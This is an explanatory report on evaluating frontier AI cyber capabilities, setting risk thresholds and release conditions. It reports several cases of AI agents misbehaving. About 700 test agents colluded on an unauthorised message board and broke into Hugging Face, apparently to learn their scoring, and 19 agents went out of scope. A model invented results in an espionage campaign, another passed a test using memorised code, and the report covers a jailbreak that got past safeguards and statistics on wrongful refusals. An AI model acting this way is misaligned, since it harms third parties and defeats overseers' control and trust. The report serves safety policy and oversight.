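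Security testing and criminal attacks often differ only in whether the network's owner gave permission. A security firm may break into a bank's network at the bank's request, but the same steps would be a crime without it. The code alone doesn't show which of the two a model is helping with.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, and every model found something worth fixing. AISI notes that some of this work, such as combining several methods into one attack, takes much the same skills as its tests of dangerous ability. A high score on those tests could therefore be a reason either to restrict a model or to give it to defenders quickly.

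The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, finds that most developers' cyber thresholds concern a model's ability to help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or to carry out a whole attack without human help. Most published cyber tests measure what a model can do alone. They have no human participants or control group, so they provide little evidence of how much more people can do with a model's help.

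### From questions to whole networks

Question sets are the easiest tests to run. A model might have to identify the unsafe line in a program or explain an error message. Such questions measure knowledge, but an agent also has to run programs, read the results and change its plan when something fails.

Capture-the-flag puzzles test some of those skills. The tester hides a piece of text, called the flag, in a small, deliberately flawed system, and the model has to find a way in and retrieve it. Scoring is easy because the model either returns the flag or doesn't. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time.

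Puzzles stop being useful once models solve nearly all of them, because two models that solve every puzzle get the same score even if one is far stronger. Models now solve about 93 per cent of Cybench, a well-known public set, and Anterola and colleagues reject it as a measure for that reason.

AISI has run into this limit with its own tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a tight cap on computation. Without that cap, the latest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate an estimate.

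Even when models don't solve every task, their scores may be too close to rank. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports success rates of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks. OpenAI's system card gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points for GPT-5.5 on these tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics cite similar scores like these as a reason to doubt Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview. The scores are evidence against a large gap between the models on short tasks, but such tasks leave out the long sequences of steps in a real attack.

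Other tests use flaws that people have found in real software. CyberGym, for example, has 1,507 tasks based on such flaws. Anterola and colleagues give a top success rate of about 20 per cent on the full set, but also list an OpenAI result of 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 on a subset. These figures are not comparable, because the newer model, the choice of tasks and OpenAI's own testing software may all have contributed to the difference.

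OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 spend days at a time looking for unknown flaws in well-protected programs, including web browsers. The model found credible flaws but did not turn any of them into a complete working attack. Its main weakness was judging which leads deserved more effort.

An attack usually takes more than finding and exploiting one flaw. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, argues in *Introducing SOLVE+* that testers need whole scenarios now that models are reaching the top scores on many single-task tests. A simulated network, or cyber range, provides such a scenario because the model must move through several machines and complete many steps in order.

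### AISI's 32-step simulated attack

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely, which requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged only about 18, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Perhaps a few hard steps near the middle stop most attempts, and a model that gets past them usually finishes.

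In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. No model had completed that range before. Anterola and colleagues list the newer version's 6 completions beside the older version's average of 22 steps, though the two figures describe different sets of attempts. If that average covered the newer version's attempts, the 4 incomplete ones would have averaged only 7 steps.

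Published results for GPT-5.5 range from one to three completions:

- 1 of 10: OpenAI's system card, reporting AISI's tests before the launch. The OpenAI web version still gave this figure at the end of May.
- 2 of 10: Digital Watch, reporting AISI's own account of its evaluation. Anterola and colleagues also use this figure but credit it to the system card.
- 3 of 10: AISI's report from May.

None of these sources explains the change. GPT-5.5's average score on AISI's expert puzzles also rose, from 66.7 per cent in the system card to 71.4 per cent in Digital Watch's account, while GPT-5.4's stayed at 52.4 per cent. AISI may therefore have tested GPT-5.5 again or received a later version.

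AISI has since tested two models from Chinese developers on the range. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier and averaged 11 steps. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. The highest scores on the range still date from spring 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. Epoch AI describes one of them, Claude Mythos 5, as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks.

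### Why a threshold must fix the budget

An agent attacking a network reads the output of each command, reasons about it and tries again. All this text uses up tokens, and the attempt ends when the agent reaches its token limit. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the cyber range The Last Ones, and reports that no model finished it with fewer than 30 million.

A small token budget lowers results most on long tasks, because the agent runs out of tokens before finishing and may look incapable when it only needed a larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that, for about 8 per cent of AISI's cyber tasks, models succeeded only with budgets above 10 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular recommend large budgets.

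Anterola and colleagues report that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress on The Last Ones by up to 59 per cent. Progress rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase adds a similar number of steps. A model that completed 10 steps with 10 million tokens might complete 16 with 100 million and, if the pattern continued, 22 with a billion.

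A threshold such as "the model completes the range" therefore means little unless it specifies a token budget. A developer that allowed 10 million tokens could truthfully report that its model never finished, even if a similar model finished when a rival allowed 100 million. Anterola and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the budget at 100 million, but AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond that. If a model fails at 100 million tokens, that is some reassurance about misuse by a small gang, but much less about misuse by a state that can spend more.

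OpenAI's system card reports that Irregular found the average cost of each success in its long attack scenarios fell by a factor of 2.7 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A budget fixed only in tokens may represent less and less money over time. Testers could also set a budget in dollars, based on what the attacker described in the threshold could afford.

A system's success also depends on the instructions it receives. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on 15 real web applications and 8 simulated company networks containing 156 machines in total. The strongest, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex coding software, solved 16.1 per cent of the web tasks and 31.7 per cent of the network tasks. More specific hints raised these rates to 33.0 and 46.3 per cent. A person who knows where to look could get much more from the model than someone who gives it only an address. A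 usable threshold has to state the hints and the agent software as well as the budget.

### What ten attempts can show

Each attempt on a long range is expensive, so testers usually make only a few. The share that succeeds may be far from the model's true success rate, which is the share that would succeed over a very large number of attempts. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the true rates reasonably compatible with the result.

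Ten failures show how wide the interval can be. If a model's true rate is p, its chance of failing ten times in a row is (1 − p)^10. The Clopper–Pearson method sets the upper limit where this chance falls to 2.5 per cent:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.31

A model that never finishes in ten attempts could therefore have a true success rate of almost a third. The same method gives these intervals for the results on The Last Ones:

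| Completed in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the true rate | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI's system card) |
| 2 | 3% to 56% | GPT-5.5 (Digital Watch) |
| 3 | 7% to 65% | GPT-5.5 (AISI, May); Mythos Preview, first version |
| 6 | 26% to 88% | Mythos Preview, newer version |

The differences between the three figures for GPT-5.5 look less important because their intervals overlap almost completely. Even the rise from 3 to 6 completions for Mythos Preview is weak evidence of improvement on this range. If both versions had a true completion rate of about 45 per cent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on the industrial range is further evidence that it is stronger.

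A single success always satisfies Anterola and colleagues' rule that the lower limit must exceed zero, even in 1,000 attempts. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 1 per cent has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, but a 63 per cent chance in 100. Anterola and colleagues require testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, which at least stops a developer from ending the test early while its model has no successes.

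A stricter rule would set a minimum success rate, such as by requiring a lower confidence limit above 5 per cent, but it would also need more attempts. A model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would reach the required three successes in ten attempts only about a third of the time. With 50 attempts, it would need seven successes and would reach that number about 90 per cent of the time, but the test could use 5 billion tokens.

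Showing that a model is below the threshold takes even more work. A developer would need 72 attempts with no successes to bring the upper limit on the success rate below 5 per cent. When testers make only ten attempts, "did not cross the threshold" may just mean that they didn't test enough.

For its own ranges, OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 12 for the older GPT-5.3-Codex. This scoring is good at revealing an ability, but a model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt would still pass a scenario about 81 per cent of the time. A 10 per cent success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed. If the first failure would alert the victim, the attacker needs a much more reliable model.

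### What a network without defenders leaves out

AISI points out that the network in The Last Ones has no active defenders and lacks security tools that companies often use, and that the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The model can therefore try one thing after another, while staff at a well-run company might notice the first clumsy attempt and disconnect the machine. The model also starts inside the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it can break in.

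AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access. The success rate of 6 in 10 therefore does not measure the chance of breaking into a bank. AISI's finding is still serious because many organisations have poor security and criminals can choose the easiest targets.

Some tests do include defences. Liu and colleagues added decoy machines and security software to several of their networks. The AI systems sometimes got past the defences, but they also fell for decoys and left warning signs, and their results varied between runs. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the network temporarily locks the agent out if it sets off too many defences at once. GPT-5.5 passed this scenario, while its two predecessors failed it, but a pass requires only one success in 16 attempts.

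Irregular judged that GPT-5.5 gives significant uplift to novices and moderately skilled attackers, but also found the model weak at operational security, which includes avoiding detection. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that tests include active defenders, and AISI is building ranges with them.

RAND also saw one AI model use progress that a different model had made against the same target. Resetting the network before every attempt, as Liu and colleagues do, makes the results easier to compare but would miss this effect. A real organisation that had only partly cleaned up after one attack might be easier to attack again.

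### Evidence from a real espionage campaign

Records of real attacks can show what tests leave out. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the practical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

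Outside experts questioned how much of this Anthropic had shown. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without evidence that others could verify. The report did not include technical traces that other companies could search for in their own records. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he doubted attackers could get such good results from models that often frustrated everyone else. Other critics pointed out that the attackers relied mainly on freely available tools and broke into few of their targets.

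Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so people had to check its work. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is also hard to interpret, because the human decisions may have mattered far more than their share of the work suggests. A skilled state group might have broken into the same organisations without AI, only more slowly, and there is no control group to test this.

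Even on a cautious reading, the case shows a gap in the tests. No model had completed The Last Ones in 2025, so the model that GTG-1002 used would not have met a threshold based on the first full completion. The group didn't need a model that could work entirely alone, because its members could step in when the AI got stuck. To measure this kind of help, testers would have to compare skilled teams with and without a model on the same network, as biologists compare novices in a laboratory. They could record whether each team succeeded, how long it took and how many targets it handled.

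### When no person misuses the model

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though no person had told them to. They were among about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation that were supposed to work in isolation. METR, which investigated the breach, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

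This was not misuse, because no person was deliberately using the system to cause harm. A threshold based on uplift to a novice or a criminal gang would miss such a case, because there is no attacker whose success could be compared with a baseline. Checking customers' identities would not have helped either, because the agents were running in the developer's own test. Anterola and colleagues estimate that internal use adds almost no harm, but their model counts only attacks by people.

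A threshold could still apply if it describes an ability, such as carrying out a whole attack without guidance, and doesn't name a human attacker. The breach is relevant evidence for such a threshold because the agents got into a real company's systems. But about 700 agents took part, so the result is hard to compare with a single agent's score on a simulated network.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers' frameworks separate deliberate misuse from unintentional hazards. Testing for unintentional hazards means giving an agent a target and clear limits, then recording whether it stays within them. According to OpenAI, in an evaluation that began on 25 July, AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. Testers could have missed all of these events if they had recorded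 only whether the agents completed the attack.

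## Deciding when the evidence is unclear, and who gets access

Tests of dangerous abilities are often inconclusive. A trial may be too small to detect moderate uplift, and a model that fails at ten simulated attacks may succeed at the eleventh. The assessor still has to classify the model, so it helps to agree on a default beforehand. A developer with a *permissive default* restricts a model only if tests show it is dangerous, while one with a *precautionary default* restricts it until tests have ruled the danger out.

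### Choosing a default

The better choice depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm that restrictions would prevent if it is, and C the cost of restricting it if it isn't. On average, restricting the model is better when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + H)

If H and C are equal, the developer should restrict the model only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If H is 50 times C, any probability above 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent, is enough to justify restricting it. Precaution is therefore easier to justify for biological weapons than for scam emails. No test brings p down to zero, so "ruled out" can't mean certain. A developer has to decide how small a probability it will accept, and its estimate of p will be rough.

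The default also affects how much testing developers do. Under a permissive default, a developer can release its model after testing too little to find a problem. A precautionary default requires good evidence before the developer can drop the safeguards. This is hard on small developers, who may not be able to afford a laboratory trial, and the requirement would be unworkable without a first screen.

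The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes several ways to show that a model's risk is low enough:

- Comparison: the model scores consistently lower than an older one that the developer already judged safe to release.
- Obstacles: the model can't get people past the steps that now stop them, such as laboratory work.
- Simulation: people attempt a large part of a safe, simulated attack, and the model does not seem to make success possible.

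Comparing a model with older ones takes little effort and is usually enough to reach a decision about models behind the frontier. It is less useful for the strongest models, because no older model is as capable. If such a model seems to remove the known obstacles, the developer may add safeguards as a precaution or go on to a simulation. A laboratory trial can take so long that the developer can't wait for the result before adding safeguards.

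### How developers moved towards precaution

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for any model that had reached a capability threshold, or that Anthropic had not yet determined was "sufficiently far below" it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below. Its successor, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some weapons-related tests, and some outside experts reported that it performed differently from any model they had tested before.

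According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company released Opus 4 in May 2025 with its "ASL-3" safeguards, which include filters against help with biological weapons and stronger protection of the model's weights against theft. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these safeguards and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved less and did not come close to the threshold.

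OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classes the agent as High in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by Fortune (2025), said that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, praised OpenAI's decision not to wait for proof. OpenAI then applied the same reasoning to the thinking version of GPT-5.

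GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had studied past incidents of severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, running a whole attack and working consistently. Earlier models had failed at least one of the matching tests, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed them all. OpenAI classed the model as High because it could no longer rule out that level of ability, though it did not regard the results as proof, since its simulated networks were easier to attack than well-defended real ones.

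Such a decision can be close. On the consistency test, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent and its predecessor, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent for High, scored 87. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the difference is about three attempts in 102, which chance could easily produce. OpenAI also considered other tests, but such a small difference is a poor reason to treat one model as dangerous and the other as safe.

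A precautionary label can also mislead people. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" High, while the company wrote in its announcement that it lacked definitive evidence of this. OpenAI uses "High" both for models that have reached the threshold and for models that may have. A developer could avoid the confusion by stating publicly which it means.

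*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) describes the same kind of doubt about OpenAI's highest level, Critical. The company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached that level. Its policy requires safeguards for Critical models even during development, so it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules.

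More evidence came within weeks, when Astra, in tests led by experts, found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. Precaution was the right choice in this case, because if OpenAI had waited for firm evidence, it could have worked on a Critical model for more than three weeks without the extra controls.

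A developer that applies safeguards for one threshold must still decide whether the model has reached the next one. When Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, it determined that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections. It has since judged that Claude Opus 5.5 reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons.

### Release conditions

A classification has little effect until the developer decides who can use the model. The main choices run from use inside the company to publication of the weights:

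| Release condition | Who can use the model | Example | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | Astra in August 2026 | Stop the work |
| Small test group | Selected outsiders | Astra's advanced cyber abilities at launch | Withdraw access |
| Trusted access | Identified and vetted users | OpenAI's programmes for cyber defenders | Close accounts, narrow permissions |
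| Public service | Anyone who signs up | Astra's public version | Close accounts, tighten filters |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Case E in the earlier screen | Withhold the next version |

Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove all the risk. Agents running in an OpenAI test, for example, broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes controls on internal use, including encrypting copies of the model, monitoring its actions and having staff who can stop a task. The company also required Astra-based models to pass an alignment test before staff could use them widely.

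If even restricted access seems too risky, a developer can decide not to release the model at all. Nine of the twelve safety policies that METR surveyed include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

### One model in several classes

Astra's users don't all get the same abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version is limited to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security, and refuses to create exploits. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for more advanced cyber work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts that seem risky,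 in which the model refuses a wider range of dual-use requests.

Published test scores may therefore come from a version of a product that most people can't use. OpenAI used Daybreak Blue access when it measured Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Anyone assessing the public version would need separate results for it.

Anthropic has gone further and given the versions separate names. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so an assessor who relied on the names might think they were different models. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a note from the analyst firm Futurum Group, says that Google also restricts the most cyber-capable configuration of Gemini 3.8 Flash to a separate access tier.

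The versions can belong to different classes, but the developer has to protect the weights according to what the model can do without safeguards, because a thief who copied them would get none of the public product's filters. Under ASL-3, Anthropic uses more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its servers. This makes a large model's weights slow to copy, which gives staff a better chance of noticing the theft.

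### Sorting a single request

Even vetted users make some requests that a developer should refuse, while the public makes many harmless requests about dangerous subjects. OpenAI sorts requests in both fields into three categories, which it set out in the system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and ChatGPT agent:

| Category | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Educational or legitimate work that someone could still misuse | General explanations that would not directly help with laboratory work |
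| High-risk dual use | Complex exploits, automated searches for flaws, large-scale scanning | Practical help with designing, altering or growing an agent that can reproduce |
| Harmful | Working malware, stolen passwords or data, damage to other people's systems | Help that is unlikely to have any use except in making weapons |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to answer low-risk requests in full and refuse harmful ones. For high-risk requests, the model gives as much help as it can without the dangerous details. A separate monitor checks both the request and the answer. A fast filter first detects whether the text concerns cybersecurity, and if it does, a slower reasoning model assigns a category. The system can then block the answer, pass the request to a weaker model or record a warning against the account.

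A security firm hired by a hospital and a ransomware gang might use the same words to ask a model for a way into the hospital's patient database. A developer can use four kinds of information to tell them apart.

The level of detail requested is the easiest factor to judge. A question about how hospitals usually protect patient records is low-risk whoever asks it. A request for a working exploit against a particular database is at least high-risk.

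A user's stated purpose is weak evidence of good intent, because a criminal can also claim to work for the hospital, but mentioning a ransom is much stronger evidence of bad intent. OpenAI may act against an account for high-risk dual-use work when it sees signs of malicious intent, even if the same work would be acceptable from someone else.

Checking users' identities makes false claims harder to sustain. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme helps verified users with high-risk tasks such as authorised penetration testing and malware reverse engineering. GPT-5.3-Codex offered these capabilities by default to anyone logged in, but frequent users had to verify their identity to keep them. Some requests remain off limits even to verified users, who can lose access if they keep asking for harmful actions.

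An account's history can reveal a plan that no single request would. OpenAI expects someone making a biological weapon to need a model's help repeatedly over weeks or months, and Anthropic expects most of the risk to come from long processes with repeated exchanges. OpenAI therefore counts warnings against each account and sends serious cases to human reviewers. A person who spreads the work over several accounts would be harder to notice.

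History is also harder to use when a customer passes on requests from its own users, as the supermarket in case B does. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier for each user, which could allow the developer to block one shopper who repeatedly asked the recipe assistant for malware, without cutting off the whole supermarket.

### When legitimate users are refused

The best published figures on wrong refusals come from OpenAI's tests of the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor. *Recall* is the share of risky items that a monitor flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged items that are actually risky:

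| What the monitor checked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About 63% of the prompts and about 76% of the answers that the monitor flagged were low-risk. OpenAI deliberately accepted this to catch more of the dangerous requests.

These figures don't describe ordinary use, because OpenAI filled the test with borderline cases and examples that an earlier monitor had misclassified. Most everyday requests are easier to judge, which should improve precision, but fewer of them are risky, which lowers it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says only that the company expects the measures to affect a very small part of its traffic, which could still include a large part of a security team's work.

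One OpenAI model may answer a biologist's question that another refuses. On OpenAI's test of laboratory troubleshooting, GPT-5.2-Codex refused or partly refused 0.1 per cent of questions, GPT-5.3-Codex 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.2 Thinking 30 per cent. The questions cover the stages of making a biological threat, so some refusals may have been justified. But a vaccine researcher could ask similar questions, and OpenAI's high-risk category includes work on vaccines and medicines.

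A wrong refusal can disrupt a whole task. GPT-5.3-Codex users may have their task switched to a weaker model. OpenAI warns that Astra's checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. A ChatGPT user can review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. The published figures don't measure how many hours biologists or defenders have lost this way.

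A determined attacker may still get through. People hired to test the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor found 132 confirmed cases that it should have blocked. AISI took about ten hours to develop a general way around the safeguards, which worked on 78 per cent of the forbidden requests tested when testers could try each one up to 200 times. Astra resists such attempts better, refusing 91.5 per cent of the requests in one of OpenAI's tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards vary in strength between developers, so an assessor should test them before relying on them to justify a release.

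### Who passes the vetting

Trusted access reduces the harm from wrong refusals only for people who can get it, and large institutions have an advantage. Anthropic's 2025 exemptions from its biological filters were for organisations that already had a relationship with the company and could show that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its usage rules. A big drug company can probably meet these conditions easily, but a new laboratory has no history with the developer, and an independent researcher may have no organisation to vouch for them.

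OpenAI's cyber programme is more open because individuals can apply as well as companies. But its most permissive models are available by invitation only, and a volunteer who maintains widely used software may be less likely to be invited than a bank's security team. The volunteer's need could be just as great, because a flaw in that software affects everyone who uses it. OpenAI's other support includes a free security tool for selected open-source projects and $10 million in credits for defensive work.

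A developer has reason to treat institutions differently, because they often have safety committees and managers who can check a researcher's work, and they can be held to a contract. But size alone is a poor substitute for these checks, since an employee of a large company can also misuse a model. A developer could let small applicants qualify through a university, a professional body or an established software project. It could also publish how many applicants of each kind it accepts and how long they wait, so that outsiders could see whether the process is fair.

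### Decisions for cases B to E

The four cases left from the earlier screen are invented, so the table assumes a plausible test result for each:

| Case | Class | Release condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| B. Recipe assistant on a frontier model | No special treatment | Public | Tests with harmless requests confirm that users get only recipes |
| C. The same model offered to the public, with code execution | Restricted: danger shown in cyber, not ruled out in biology | Public with safeguards; high-risk work for vetted users only | It completes a simulated network attack, and the biological trials are too small to rule out uplift |
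| D. Biological design tool | Restricted as a precaution | Vetted specialists, on the developer's servers | It beats older tools on harmless molecules, but nobody has compared specialists with and without it |
| E. Open-weight general model, months behind the frontier | Danger not ruled out | Already public; the developer withholds the next version's weights | Users can remove its safeguards, and tests can't rule out help beyond the baseline |

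The decision on C depends on its safeguards. If testers can easily get C to carry out attacks for an ordinary user, the developer should limit access to vetted users or its own staff until the safeguards improve.

The university group behind D may have no staff to vet applicants, so it might ask an institution that already screens people for access to sensitive biological work to host the tool. If a trial then showed that specialists did no better with the tool than with their usual software, the group could publish the weights.

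Classifying model E now is too late to control access to the copies people already have. The classification can still help defenders prepare for what attackers could do with the model, and help companies decide whether to offer the model as a service. The developer should have withheld the weights until tests ruled out the danger, unless equally capable models were already free to download.

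## Re-testing and reclassifying after release

A model's class depends on the tools, prompts and computing budget that testers gave it. Developers and users can improve all of these after release without retraining the model. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser or having it write several answers and choose the best, and estimated how much extra training compute would have given the same improvement. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could perform some tasks as well as one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold in most US laws and bills. The gains vary by task, so a technique that helps with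 mathematics may do little for virology.

Testers' early estimates have often been too low. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two models soon did significantly better than that trend. Task length would grow 2.8 times in a year at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. These rates compare successive models, so they don't measure how much a single model improves after release, but they show how quickly a comparison with "the frontier" goes out of date.

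A score can also be too high. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes Irregular's test of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code memorised from training contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. A model that has memorised the original code can spot what the testers changed, but that wouldn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Testing the model again on unfamiliar code would give a better estimate.

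### When to test again

An assessor should reconsider a model's class when any of these things happens:

- The developer adds tools, allows longer runs or lets customers fine-tune the model.
- Someone publishes better agent software or a better way to prompt the model.
- The developer widens access, or someone steals the weights.
- A user does something with the model that testers thought it couldn't do.
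- Testers find a fault in the original test, such as a token budget that was too small.
- A model with similar abilities becomes free to download.
- A set period passes, even if nothing seems to have changed.

Nine of the twelve developer policies that METR surveyed in December 2025 cover when or how often to test, and seven commit the developer to bringing out a model's full abilities. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as new fine-tuning options or the release of its weights. It also covers unexpectedly capable updates and distilled models. These examples all start with an action by OpenAI and don't include an outsider's improvements to agent software, which could have the same effect.

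To account for gradual improvement, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to assess a model fully after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as computing power. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this version with a policy built around published risk reports.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a model may need stronger safeguards when new attack methods appear or the software around it improves, even if the model's own abilities stay the same.

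Repeating every test every few months would be expensive, especially in biology. Testers could instead save the hardest tasks that a model failed and rerun them with the newest agent software. If the model then completed some of them, the developer would have a reason to pay for a full assessment.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

The release of a comparable open-weight model can change what a restriction achieves. Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding how long ago the best closed models scored as well as the best open ones do now. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses AISI's own cyber tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later estimate for GLM-5.3,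 and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports another from NIST.

| Source | Date | Abilities | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| NIST | September 2026 | Cyber | About 4 |
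| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

NIST's and Barry's estimates for the same model differ by two or three months, so the choice of tests matters. AISI's range also combines results from different tests, which put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks but almost seven months behind on simulated networks. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and it says its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly.

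A model can be only a few months behind the frontier and still be much less capable if the frontier has just advanced sharply. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint UK and US test in July 2026 of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write exploits, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the leading US models scored 76.2 per cent. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

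Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack. It averaged 17 steps and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model. Anterola and colleagues' proposed rule would put Kimi K3 over the cyber threshold because of this one success, although the model was far less reliable than the best closed models.

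### What a delay achieves in case E

Once an open-weight model such as case E arrives, restricting a closed model can no longer keep its abilities from the public.

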